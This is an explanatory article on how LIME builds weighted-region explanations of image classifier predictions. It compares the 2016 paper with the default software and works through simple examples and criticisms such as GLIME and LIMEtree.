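# LIME explanations of image classifiers and how people read the highlighted regions

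## What is LIME, and what was it meant to do?

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it and tried it on text and image classifiers. For an image, the explanation is a copy of the image with some regions highlighted or coloured to show what pushed the model towards or away from a particular answer. LIME finds these regions without examining the model's internal workings. It hides parts of the image, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

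### What there is to explain

An image classifier takes an image's pixels and outputs a number, normally a probability, for each class it has learned. For a photograph of a bird, a classifier of three species might output 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. People usually see only the top class, perhaps with its probability. Neither shows whether the classification depended on the bird or on the branch under it.

Looking inside the model seldom helps. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and deep neural networks often contain millions of them in many layers, as Ghauth and Kustiawan (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Cancer Classification in Medical Imaging*, point out. A linear model is much easier to read. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field, write it as

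y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ

where y is the output, a₀ a baseline, each x an input and each k the coefficient of that input. The sign of a coefficient gives the direction in which its input moves the output, and its size gives how far. With a handful of meaningful inputs, a person can read such a model off the page. Photographs spoil this, because their inputs are pixels, and a pixel on its own gives a person no clue (Mumuni and Mumuni make this point as well). So anyone who wants to explain an image classifier needs a simpler model and also larger units than pixels. LIME supplies both.

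A black-box classifier is a model that assigns classes to inputs and that people study only through its inputs and outputs, because its internal workings are either inaccessible or unhelpful to them. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why one X-ray got a high score for pneumonia, while a global explanation covers how the model scores X-rays in general. The explanation for one X-ray may not apply to the next. LIME gives local explanations, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, advises against using it where they need a consistent account of a model's predictions overall.

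### Attribution, saliency maps and surrogates

Many explanation methods work by feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its share in the output. Painting these numbers over an image produces a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image credited with influencing the model's output. Ecologists who identify species from photographs can use such maps to check whether a classifier is responding to the animal or to the vegetation, ice or shadows around it. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (2026) recommends one family of saliency methods for this purpose.

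The methods in that family, of which Grad-CAM is the best known, compute their maps from the internal layers of a neural network. LIME instead fits a surrogate model, a simple model (here a linear one) that imitates the classifier around one input, so it doesn't need the internal layers. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, call the classifier the "primary" model and the surrogate the "secondary" model. They illustrate the idea with a curve, a polynomial of degree five, and a straight line that follows it closely near one chosen point. Near that point, raising the input lowers the prediction, and the line describes this fairly. But around x = 7 raising the input raises the prediction, so the line is wrong there, and the line alone doesn't show where it stops being accurate.

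For images, the surrogate's inputs are superpixels, or regions, which are patches of pixels, usually connected and similar in colour, that LIME keeps or hides as a unit. Each region has a coefficient in the surrogate, called its region weight, and the weights determine which regions the user sees highlighted and in what colour. LIME is applied after training and does not change the classifier. Mumuni and Mumuni state that, for after-the-fact methods in general, the explanation may not follow the true rationale of the prediction. This applies to LIME because the weights belong to the surrogate, and nothing in the classifier corresponds to them.

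### Trust in a prediction, trust in a model

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help people with two decisions about trusting a classifier. A user may have to decide whether to act on a single prediction, and anyone deploying a model has to decide whether it will behave reasonably in real use.

The paper's example of the first decision is a doctor using a model that predicts flu. LIME lists the symptoms behind the prediction: sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can then use medical knowledge to judge these reasons and accept or reject the prediction. The plan depends on the user knowing enough to make that judgement.

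For the second decision, developers had mostly relied on accuracy, measured on examples they had kept back from training. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this insufficient. They cite a case in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the class to be predicted, in the training data and the validation data alike. A model that exploits the number will do well on both and badly on new patients. Their own example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts kept back from training. LIME's explanation of one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A cue like this is a spurious feature: it goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general use. (The paper's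 best-known image experiment, with huskies and wolves, planted one deliberately.)

According to the paper, an explanation must meet several requirements to serve these purposes. One is that it must be interpretable, meaning that the person receiving it can understand it. A linear model with thousands of non-zero weights is not interpretable, even though anyone may inspect each weight. Interpretability also depends on the audience, and the explanation may need different units from the classifier's. An image classifier works on three colour values per pixel, while a person more easily understands patches that are either present or absent.

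The explanation must also be locally faithful, meaning that it must match how the classifier behaves near the input being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that only a complete description of a model could be completely faithful to it, so they asked for a match only near that input. They accepted that a feature could matter there but not elsewhere, or the reverse. The closeness of the match is called fidelity. Fidelity trades off against interpretability, because a surrogate short enough to read is less able to imitate a complicated classifier.

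Finally, the method must be model-agnostic, meaning it works with any classifier, including future ones. This lets developers compare competing models using the same kind of explanation.

A single explanation is not enough to decide whether to trust a whole model. For that, the 2016 paper introduced SP-LIME, which picks a small set of explained examples, chosen to be representative and to repeat each other as little as possible. SP-LIME suits text because the same word appears in many documents, so its importance can be added up across them. Regions of photographs do not recur in that way, and Ribeiro and colleagues left the image version for future work. For images, the paper therefore offered only a way to explain predictions one at a time, and anyone who wanted a view of the whole model had to find another way to choose which images to examine.

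### The guitar picture

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, demonstrates the method on images with a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The image classifier was Inception, which Google had trained in the mid-2010s. Its top answer, electric guitar, was wrong but close, with a probability of 0.32. Acoustic guitar followed at 0.24 and Labrador at 0.21.

LIME explains each class separately, so this photograph yields three explanations. Each shows the user the name of a class and at most ten regions of the photograph, with everything else greyed out. The regions for electric guitar include the fretboard, which Ribeiro and colleagues identified as the reason the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. They found the regions for all three classes "quite natural to humans". They concluded that the explanation for electric guitar should increase trust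 in the classifier even though its first answer was wrong, because the mistake was not unreasonable.

It is worth being literal about what such a picture contains. It contains shapes cut out of a photograph. The word "fretboard" does not appear in it; the researchers supplied that. Nor does it give any sizes, so a region with a very large weight looks the same as one that barely made the ten. Regions that lowered the score for electric guitar are missing as well, since Ribeiro and colleagues chose to show only positive weights. (Other displays include them: Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method and its variants, show a gorilla whose regions are green where they raise the score for "gorilla" and red where they lower it.)

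The picture also does not quite show why the classifier preferred electric to acoustic guitar, which is what most people would want to know. Each explanation concerns the probability of one class. The fretboard may well have raised both guitar scores, and a user who wants to know why one was higher has to compare two pictures by eye. The example is also weak evidence about LIME, because it is one image interpreted by the people who built the method. They offered it as an illustration, which is fair, but many readers have met LIME through pictures of this kind.

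### How widely people use it

LIME is among the most cited methods of its kind. Knab and colleagues report that 21,343 papers had cited the 2016 paper as of 21 January 2025. In December 2024, Stadler and colleagues searched the Scopus database for articles with the method's full name in the title, keywords or abstract, and found a little over 1,000. The two counts come from different sources, but a gap of about twenty to one suggests that most papers that cite LIME do so in passing. On GitHub, where LIME's developers publish its code, about 12,200 users had starred it by late 2026, according to Star History's *marcotcr/lime*.

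Reviews of medical imaging studies give a better idea of how often LIME is actually used, but their counts depend heavily on which studies they include. Ghauth and Kustiawan reviewed 46 studies of cancer imaging published between 2020 and early 2026, and included only studies that used an explanation method and evaluated it. LIME appeared in 15 of them, Grad-CAM in 34, and SHAP (which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory) in 10. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* included classifiers of mouth photographs whether or not researchers had explained them, and found LIME in 1 of 127 studies and Grad-CAM in 31. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, LIME is one of the three most common explanation methods, but only 40 of the 213 studies used any. So LIME is a standard choice among researchers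 who explain their image classifiers, but most researchers in these fields do not explain theirs.

Researchers are also still studying the method itself, ten years after its introduction. *Inpainting Insights* (July 2026) proposes filling the hidden regions with photorealistic content, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (September 2026) examines how dividing images of documents into regions affects the explanations.

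### Two questions about one picture

*Explainable AI in healthcare*, a review from April 2026, describes a typical application. A research team trained a network on 12,446 CT images to distinguish normal kidneys from those with a cyst, tumour or stone, and added explanations from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. The team reported that the explanations could improve transparency and make clinicians more willing to accept the system. It mainly evaluated the classifier's performance and reported no measurement of how faithful or stable the explanations were.

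The claim about transparency combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the highlighted regions really moved the classifier's output as shown. For LIME, this depends on how well the surrogate approximates the classifier. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of networks that predict how authentic an image looks to people, applies a strict standard, under which the coefficients of a surrogate that approximates the model badly do not count as explanations. A researcher can check this first claim on a computer, without human viewers.

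The other question is whether a person who looks at the picture draws the right conclusion from it. The evidence for that has to come from people, not computation, and their reading can depend on things unrelated to the classifier. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites work by Ihongbe and colleagues in which clinicians could view explanations favourably, but the usefulness of the explanations depended on their clarity, their colours, the mental effort they required and the risk of automation bias, the habit of relying on whatever a machine produces.

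The surrogate can match the classifier badly, or a viewer can misread the highlighted region, and either can happen without the other. In the guitar picture, the surrogate may have matched Inception well, but a viewer who says "fretboard" would still be wrong if the strings, which lie in the same region, raised the score. If the surrogate matched badly, even a viewer who identifies every region correctly has learned nothing about Inception.

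## How does LIME turn one prediction into weighted regions?

How well a surrogate matches the classifier depends on how LIME builds it. The procedure has two versions, which differ at nearly every step. One is in the 2016 paper, and the other is in the Python software that the paper's first author published. Anyone who installs LIME and keeps the default settings is running the software's version. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes that version step by step to analyse it mathematically. The description still fits because the published code has the same defaults. As of a May 2025 check, the project's entry in the Ecosyste.ms directory, *Lime*, dated the last change to July 2024.

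### Cutting up the image

For each explanation, LIME divides the image once into fixed regions, with every pixel in exactly one region. Ribeiro and colleagues left the choice of method open ("any standard algorithm"), but the software uses quickshift. Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups pixels that are close together in that space. The regions may not match the objects in the image.

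Users of quickshift don't set the number of regions directly. In Garreau and Mardaoui's paper, quickshift divides one photograph into 72 regions, and they report that about 100 is usual in their experiments. In tidymodels' R version of LIME, the user requests a number of regions, and the default is 50.

### Masks and perturbed images

LIME describes each partly hidden copy of the image with a mask that has a one for each region it keeps and a zero for each region it hides. The original image's mask is all ones. With 60 regions there are 2⁶⁰ possible masks, about a billion billion, so LIME uses only a random sample of them.

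The software takes 1,000 samples. The first is the original image, and for each of the others the software keeps each region independently with probability 1/2. Ribeiro and colleagues described a different method, which first draws the number of regions to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks that many regions at random. Their method produces far more images that closely resemble the original.

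LIME then has to turn each mask into an image. A classifier such as Inception expects a complete rectangle of pixels, so LIME can't cut a region out and leave a hole. It paints over the region with a fill. For a pixel in region j,

new value = zⱼ × original value + (1 − zⱼ) × fill value

where zⱼ is the mask's entry for region j. If zⱼ is 1, the second term vanishes and the pixel stays as it was. If zⱼ is 0, only the fill remains. For a colour image LIME does this separately for red, green and blue.

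In the 2016 paper, LIME fills hidden regions with grey. The software by default fills each region with its own average colour, so a patch of clear blue sky looks almost the same after LIME hides it. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that such a region could get a weight near zero even if it affects the classifier's prediction. The comments in the code describe this default as the mean colour of the image, but the code computes a separate mean for each region. The user can also choose one colour for all hidden regions.

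### Querying the classifier

LIME then runs the classifier on each perturbed image and records the probability it gives the class being explained. LIME fits the surrogate to these probabilities, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 affects the fit even when the top class stays the same.

Each run of the classifier gives a probability for every class, so LIME can explain several classes using the same runs. By default, the software explains the five classes with the highest probability for the original image, fitting a separate surrogate for each class to the same 1,000 sets of outputs.

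Running the classifier on the samples takes most of the time when the classifier is slow. The total time depends on the number of samples and the speed of the classifier, not on the size of the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 samples, took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by Inception, an image classifier, took about ten minutes.

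### How much each sample counts

LIME is supposed to describe the classifier near the original image, so it gives each perturbed image a sample weight that falls as more of the image disappears. (This is separate from a region weight.) The function that sets the sample weight is called a kernel. In the paper it is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original image, z a perturbed image, D(x, z) the distance between them, and σ the kernel width. An identical copy has distance 0 and weight 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A smaller σ makes it fall faster. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues suggested the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

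The software measures distance between masks, and uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. When one list is all ones and the other has s zeros among its d entries, this simplifies to

D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

and the sample weight is exp(−D² / (2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. The extra 2 means that the software's width and the paper's are not on the same scale: 0.25 in the software corresponds to a σ of about 0.35 in the paper's formula.

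As Garreau and Mardaoui point out, the weight the software gives each altered image depends only on how many regions LIME hides, so hiding a small patch of grass affects the weight as much as hiding half the sky. visualime's *Low-level building blocks*, the documentation for another implementation that uses the same kernel, warns that this measure is only rough when regions differ greatly in size or the image varies a lot.

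### Fitting the surrogate

The paper states the whole task as one formula:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

ξ(x) is the explanation of image x. G is a family of models simple enough for a person to read, and g is one of them. f is the classifier's output for the class in question. L is the loss, which measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The two terms correspond to the paper's two demands, fidelity and interpretability, and LIME looks for the model with the smallest total. The formula also allows decision trees or lists of rules as surrogates, but Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models:

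g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … + w_d z′_d

with z′ the mask that belongs to perturbed image z, and w₁ to w_d the region weights. Their loss is the weighted squared loss,

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

For each perturbed image, LIME squares the difference between the classifier's output and the surrogate's, then multiplies it by the sample weight. It then adds up the results for all the images.

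The paper's penalty, Ω(g), is zero if at most K region weights are nonzero and infinite otherwise, so the surrogate can use at most K regions (K was 10 for the guitar picture). Finding the best K regions exactly is impractical, since 60 regions can form about 75 billion different sets of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues instead selected K regions with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total absolute size of the coefficients and so pushes many of them to exactly zero. They then refitted the weights of those regions by least squares, without the Lasso penalty.

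By default, the software uses ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. Ridge shrinks coefficients but hardly ever makes one exactly zero, so every region stays in the surrogate. The software can select regions before the fit, using Lasso or other methods, but its default limit is 100,000 regions, more than any ordinary photograph has. The software also adds an intercept, a constant equal to the surrogate's predicted output when every region is hidden.

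The default ridge penalty has little effect on the region weights. Garreau and Mardaoui set it to zero in their analysis, reasoning that a penalty of 1 is small next to the loss from 1,000 samples, at least with around 100 regions. With 60 regions and the default kernel, the penalty shrinks each weight by roughly 1%.

### Displaying the result

LIME now has a weight for every region. By default, the software marks the five regions with the largest positive weights on the image. The user can ask for more regions, or for positive regions in green and negative ones in red. The explanation is short mostly because the software limits how many regions it displays. A sixth region doesn't appear even if its weight is nearly the same as the fifth's, although the surrogate used it.

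| Step | Ribeiro and colleagues | Default software, after Garreau and Mardaoui |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | any standard algorithm | quickshift |
| Masks | draw the number of regions to keep, then the regions | keep each region with probability 1/2 |
| Fill | grey | the region's mean colour |
| Distance | L2 | cosine, between masks |
| Kernel width | left open | 0.25 |
| Samples | left open | 1,000 |
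| Fit | Lasso selects K regions, then least squares | ridge regression on all regions |
| Regions shown | ten in the guitar picture | five |

Other packages that offer LIME have their own defaults. The R version covers hidden regions with grey and takes 1,000 samples. Xplique, an explanation library for neural networks, takes 150 samples, uses Euclidean (L2) distance with a kernel width of 45, and doubles the ridge penalty. DIANNA's *lime_image* wraps the original software but raises the number of samples to 5,000 and the kernel width to 25. Readers can't determine these settings from a paper that reports only that it used LIME.

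### An example with three regions

Suppose a photograph of a wolf has only three regions: snow, head and body. Suppose also that the classifier's score for "wolf" is a plain sum, with 0.6 for visible snow, 0.2 for a visible head and 0.1 for a visible body. LIME doesn't know this rule and can only hide regions and read off scores. Three regions allow eight masks, few enough to try them all:

| Snow | Head | Body | "Wolf" score |
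|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

If all eight samples count equally and there is no ridge penalty, a region's weight is the mean score with the region kept minus the mean score with it hidden.

- Snow: (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6)/4 − (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.0)/4 = 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.6
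- Head: (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.2)/4 − (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.0)/4 = 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.2
- Body: (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1)/4 − (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.0)/4 = 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.1

These are the numbers in the hidden rule. The subtraction works because head and body appear equally often on both sides of the snow comparison, so their contributions cancel.

It also agrees with a result that Garreau and Mardaoui proved for the software's sampling. With a very large kernel width and many samples, the weight of a region settles at

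2 × (mean score with the region kept − mean score over all samples)

For snow, twice the difference between the "kept" mean and the overall mean is 2 × (0.75 − 0.45), again 0.6. The two calculations must agree because LIME keeps each region half the time, so the overall mean is halfway between the "kept" and "hidden" means.

Because the rule is a plain sum, a linear surrogate can match it perfectly, and weighting the samples unequally wouldn't change the answer. Ridge regression on 1,000 samples spread evenly over the eight masks would shrink the weight for snow slightly, from 0.6 to 0.598. Real classifiers are rarely plain sums. In a real photograph, LIME also can't try every mask, so the effects of the other regions cancel only approximately, and the remaining error is one reason two runs can give different results.

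LIME could have explained this classifier's prediction with four queries: the full image, and then the image with each region hidden in turn. Hiding the snow alone lowers the score by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3. Random masks are more useful when the classifier can rely on another cue after one is hidden. In an experiment on product reviews, Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a simpler procedure that removes words one at a time. The simpler procedure did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction. The same could happen with a photograph if a classifier recognises a wolf from either its head or its body.

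### How local is "local"?

The 2016 paper explains locality with a drawing. A curved boundary separates two classes, and a cross marks the example to be explained. Samples are scattered around the cross, drawn larger the closer they are to it. A straight line fits the boundary well near the cross.

For images, the default software draws almost none of those nearby samples. It hides each region with a probability of one half, so for a photograph with 60 regions, it hides about 30 on average, and some 97% of masks hide between 22 and 38. Here is how the default kernel weights different amounts of hiding, and how often each amount occurs.

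| Regions hidden, out of 60 | Sample weight | Chance of hiding this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | about 5 in 100 billion |
| 15 | 0.87 | about 7 in 100,000 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 55% |
| 45 | 0.14 | over 99.99% |

The random samples practically never include a slightly altered copy of the image, such as one with nine tenths of its regions intact. Even a copy with three quarters intact turns up in only about one run in fifteen. The software adds the original image to the set, but it is only one sample in a thousand.

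The kernel can't make up for this, because it can only reweight the samples that exist, and an image with half its regions hidden still counts half as much as the original. The weighted average number of hidden regions is about 29, compared with 30 without the kernel. The surrogate therefore mostly imitates the classifier's behaviour on images with half their regions painted over. Using more regions doesn't help, since the hidden share then settles even closer to one half.

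Other settings change the results considerably. In the paper's scheme, every number of kept regions is equally likely. If this means drawing regions without repeats, more than a tenth of the samples would hide six regions or fewer. By contrast, DIANNA's default kernel width of 25 gives every sample a weight above 0.999 unless the user changes the distance measure, because cosine distance between masks never exceeds 1. With weights this similar, the kernel has almost no effect, as in the three-region example.

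### The GLIME criticism

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) make non-local sampling one of their main criticisms of LIME. They argue that an explanation can't be local if the samples aren't, however they are weighted afterwards. On photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, they found that LIME's perturbed images were typically about 0.7 times as far from the original as an all-black image is. Blacking out half the image would give about the same distance (the square root of one half is 0.71). The default mean-colour fill should leave the pixels closer to their original values, but the classifier still loses the detail in half the regions.

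They also object that LIME changes each pixel in only one direction. A pixel in a perturbed image has either its original value or the value of the fill, which they call the reference. If the fill is darker than the region, LIME tests only the effect of darkening the region, not of brightening it. A different fill changes the pixels in a different direction and may give a different explanation.

Tan and colleagues also argue that LIME's sample weights are close to zero. For an image with 20 regions, half of them hidden, they calculate a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so small that the ridge penalty overwhelms the data and pushes all the region weights towards zero. This is correct for the settings they used, but not for the software's defaults. Their appendix records that they switched the distance to L2, as the 2016 paper recommends for images, but kept the width of 0.25, which the software pairs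 with cosine distance. Under the default settings, the same half-hidden image has a weight of 0.50. Someone running the software with those defaults therefore shouldn't expect to see the experimental results they report for LIME at that width.

The complaint about distance survives this correction and arguably gets stronger, because the default kernel barely discounts the distant samples.

GLIME is their alternative, a general framework in which the user chooses how to draw the samples. One version, GLIME-Binomial, builds the kernel into the draw. It hides each region with probability

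1 / (1 + e^(1/σ²))

and then lets all samples count equally. Tan and colleagues prove that, given enough samples, this leads to the same explanation as LIME with their L2 kernel, and that it needs far fewer samples to get there. The kernel width now controls directly how much of the image disappears. With 60 regions, a width of 5 hides about 29 of them on average, a width of 1 about 16, and a width of 0.5 about one. At 0.25 the formula hides a region about once in nine million draws, so nearly every "perturbed" image would be the untouched original, and a surrogate has nothing to learn from identical images. A user who wants locality therefore has to pick a width that is small but still lets some regions disappear.

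GLIME-Gauss drops the fill. It adds random noise from a bell curve to the image, so the samples surround the original at a distance that depends on the strength of the noise. This answers both objections, but it also changes what the weights measure. LIME's masks compare images with the snow to images without it. Under weak noise, the snow is visible in every sample, so the surrogate can only capture how the score responds to small disturbances of it. Someone who suspects that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow would want LIME's comparison, which requires images that differ a lot from the photograph.

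## What does a region's weight mean, and how well does it match the classifier?

Suppose LIME explains a "wolf" prediction and gives the snow a weight of 0.3. This weight is a slope in the surrogate, whose output is 0.3 higher when a mask keeps the snow than when it hides it. The classifier has no such slope, so the weight's meaning for the classifier is less obvious. Garreau and Mardaoui worked it out mathematically.

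### A difference between two averages

LIME draws its masks at random, so its weights vary from run to run. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the weights approach fixed values as the number of samples grows, and that these values depend only on the classifier, the image and LIME's settings. When the kernel width is very large, a region's weight approaches the mean output with the region kept minus the mean output with it hidden, as in the three-region wolf example. This holds for any classifier, not only for classifiers that add up a score for each region.

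A weight of 0.3 therefore means that the "wolf" probability is on average 0.3 higher when the snow is visible, in images where LIME has hidden about half of the other regions. Removing only the snow from the original photograph could lower the probability by much more than 0.3, or not at all.

The theorem also gives a sample size that guarantees weights close to the limit, but it is too large to use in practice. It grows with the seventh power of the number of regions and with e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. For 60 regions and the default width of 0.25, the product of those two factors alone is about 10⁴⁰. Garreau and Mardaoui concede that the guarantee is poor when there are many regions or the kernel is narrow. Their experiments on simple classifiers still produced weights near the predicted values with 1,000 samples.

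They also showed that the explanations are linear in the classifier, meaning that if a classifier's output is the sum of two functions, each region's weight is the sum of its weights for those functions. This offers a way to answer the still-open question of why Inception preferred electric to acoustic guitar in the guitar picture. Subtracting each region's weight for "acoustic guitar" from its weight for "electric guitar" gives the explanation LIME would have produced for the difference between the two probabilities, provided that both explanations use the same masks and the surrogate keeps every region, as the default software does. A fretboard that raised both probabilities equally would have a weight of zero.

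The weights are in units of probability, but a linear surrogate can output numbers below 0 or above 1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, discusses fitting the surrogate to logits instead. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and can be any real number. The drawback is that the weights then describe changes in the logit, which are less directly related to the classifier's decision. Adding 2 to the logit raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but raises 0.993 to only 0.999.

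### Two classifiers simple enough to check

Garreau and Mardaoui then calculated the weights for classifiers whose workings they knew completely. One was linear: it multiplies each pixel's value by a coefficient and adds up the results. For this classifier, at any kernel width, the weight βⱼ of region j is

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ × (xᵤ − x̄ᵤ), summed over the pixels u in region j

where λᵤ is the classifier's coefficient for pixel u, xᵤ the pixel's value and x̄ᵤ the value of the fill. A region's weight thus depends on how sensitive the classifier is to its pixels and also on how much the fill changes them. In one demonstration on a handwritten digit, the coefficients were largest in the lower right corner, but a region there contained only black pixels. With a black fill it got a weight of zero, since hiding it changed nothing.

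The default mean-colour fill can have the same effect on a region that isn't black. For example, a region might have four pixels with values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each with a coefficient of 0.5. With a black fill, the region's weight is 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0. With the mean-colour fill, every pixel becomes 0.5, the differences cancel, and the weight is 0. The default settings would therefore give the region zero weight even if the classifier responded only to its average brightness.

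The other classifier was a shape detector for greyscale images that outputs 1 if every pixel in a certain shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies in one region, LIME correctly gives that region a weight of 1 and all others 0. If the shape extends over p regions and hidden regions are filled with black, the detector outputs 1 only when LIME leaves all p visible. When one of them is visible, the others are all visible with probability 1/2^(p−1), and when it is hidden, the output is always 0. So with a large kernel width, each of the p regions gets a weight of about 1/2^(p−1).

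The last column of the next table gives R-squared, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always guessing the mean. For this detector, R-squared equals p/(2^p − 1).

| Regions containing the shape | Weight of each | Sum of the weights | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
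| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Garreau and Mardaoui describe the importance as evenly divided among the regions, and find this sensible. The weights are equal, but "divided" is inexact because with more than two regions they add up to less than 1. With five regions, they add up to less than a third, even though the detector depends on the shape just as completely in the last row as in the first. With ten regions, though, only about one random mask in 1,024 keeps the whole shape, so a run of 1,000 samples might include no example of the detector firing apart from the original image.

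The size of each region's share of the shape doesn't affect its weight. If one region contains all but a sliver of the shape and its neighbour contains the sliver, both get 0.5. This happens because the detector is all-or-nothing, whereas a real network would usually still detect the shape with a few pixels missing. Even so, a small weight can come from a region that doesn't affect the classifier's output or from one piece of an object that the output depends on.

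### Both, or either

Two hypothetical classifiers look at only two regions of a wolf photograph, the snow and the head. One outputs 1 for "wolf" only if both regions are visible, and the other outputs 1 if either is. Both output 1 for the full photograph. Here are their outputs for all four masks, with those of the surrogates LIME would fit if it weighted all masks equally and used no ridge penalty.

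| Snow | Head | Needs both | Its surrogate | Needs either | Its surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

For the classifier that requires both snow and head, the mean output is 0.5 with the snow kept and 0 with it hidden, so snow gets a weight of 0.5. For the classifier that requires either one, the means are 1 and 0.5, so snow again gets 0.5. Head also gets 0.5 in both cases. Each surrogate is off by 0.25 on each of the four masks, so its squared errors add up to 0.25. The total variation is 0.75, so R-squared is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or 2/3, for both classifiers.

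The two explanations have the same region weights and fit their classifiers equally well, so a viewer can't tell from the picture which classifier produced it. The difference between the classifiers matters to anyone worried about the snow, because cropping it out drops the first classifier's output from 1 to 0 but doesn't change the second's.

A third classifier, which adds 0.5 for snow and 0.5 for head, would get the same weights, but the surrogate's R-squared would be 1. The surrogates for the first two classifiers differ only in their intercept, −0.25 for one and 0.25 for the other, which the highlighted image doesn't show.

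The default kernel changes these numbers by an amount that depends on how many other regions there are. If the photograph contained only the snow and the head, both regions would get weights of almost exactly 1 for the classifier that needs both, and almost exactly 0 for the classifier that needs only one. This is because the mask that hides everything would count for almost nothing under the kernel, and hiding one region makes the first classifier fail but doesn't affect the second. In a photograph with 60 regions, 58 of them irrelevant, the weights would be about 0.51 and 0.49. Chance alone moves a weight by around 0.017 in a run of 1,000 samples, which is enough to hide that gap, so the two classifiers remain more or less tied for ordinary photographs.

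With a real classifier, a region's weight can be far from the amount the region adds to the probability. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) explained a photograph that the Inception v3 network had labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. They divided it into 11 regions, and LIME gave the two most important, which were adjacent, weights of 0.4 and 0.3. When they hid everything except the first region, the probability was still 77%. When they uncovered the second as well, it rose to 81%. Based on its weight, the second region should have added 30 percentage points, but it added only 4. The first region was nearly enough by itself, and the second might have been too, but they didn't test it alone.

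Sokol and Flach's remedy is to use a regression tree as the surrogate. The tree splits the perturbed images by whether a given region is visible, then splits each group again by another region. It can represent "both" and "either" as different branches, and they show that under certain conditions it can match the classifier perfectly. But the tree can be large, because 11 regions give 2,048 masks and in the worst case it might need a separate leaf for each.

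Amoukou and Brunel (2026) raise a related objection in *Regional Explanations*. They argue that when a model applies different rules to different inputs, an explanation of one prediction shouldn't credit features used only by a rule that didn't apply. They show mathematically that Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, can fail this requirement, and report that LIME also has trouble identifying the right features in such models. Their work concerns variables in general, but the same problem can arise with image regions. For example, a bird classifier might check the wing if the head is visible and the branch if it isn't. In a photograph where the head is visible, the branch plays no part in the prediction, but LIME hides the head in half its samples. With equal sample weights, the wing and the branch each get 0.5, and the head, which determines which rule applies, gets 0.

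### LIME and integrated gradients

Garreau and Mardaoui used their linear result to connect LIME with another method, integrated gradients. A gradient measures how fast the classifier's output changes as a pixel changes slightly. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that fade from a baseline image to the original, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. Garreau and Mardaoui used LIME's fill as the baseline and added up the results within each region. If the classifier is smooth enough, this sum should be close to LIME's weight for that region.

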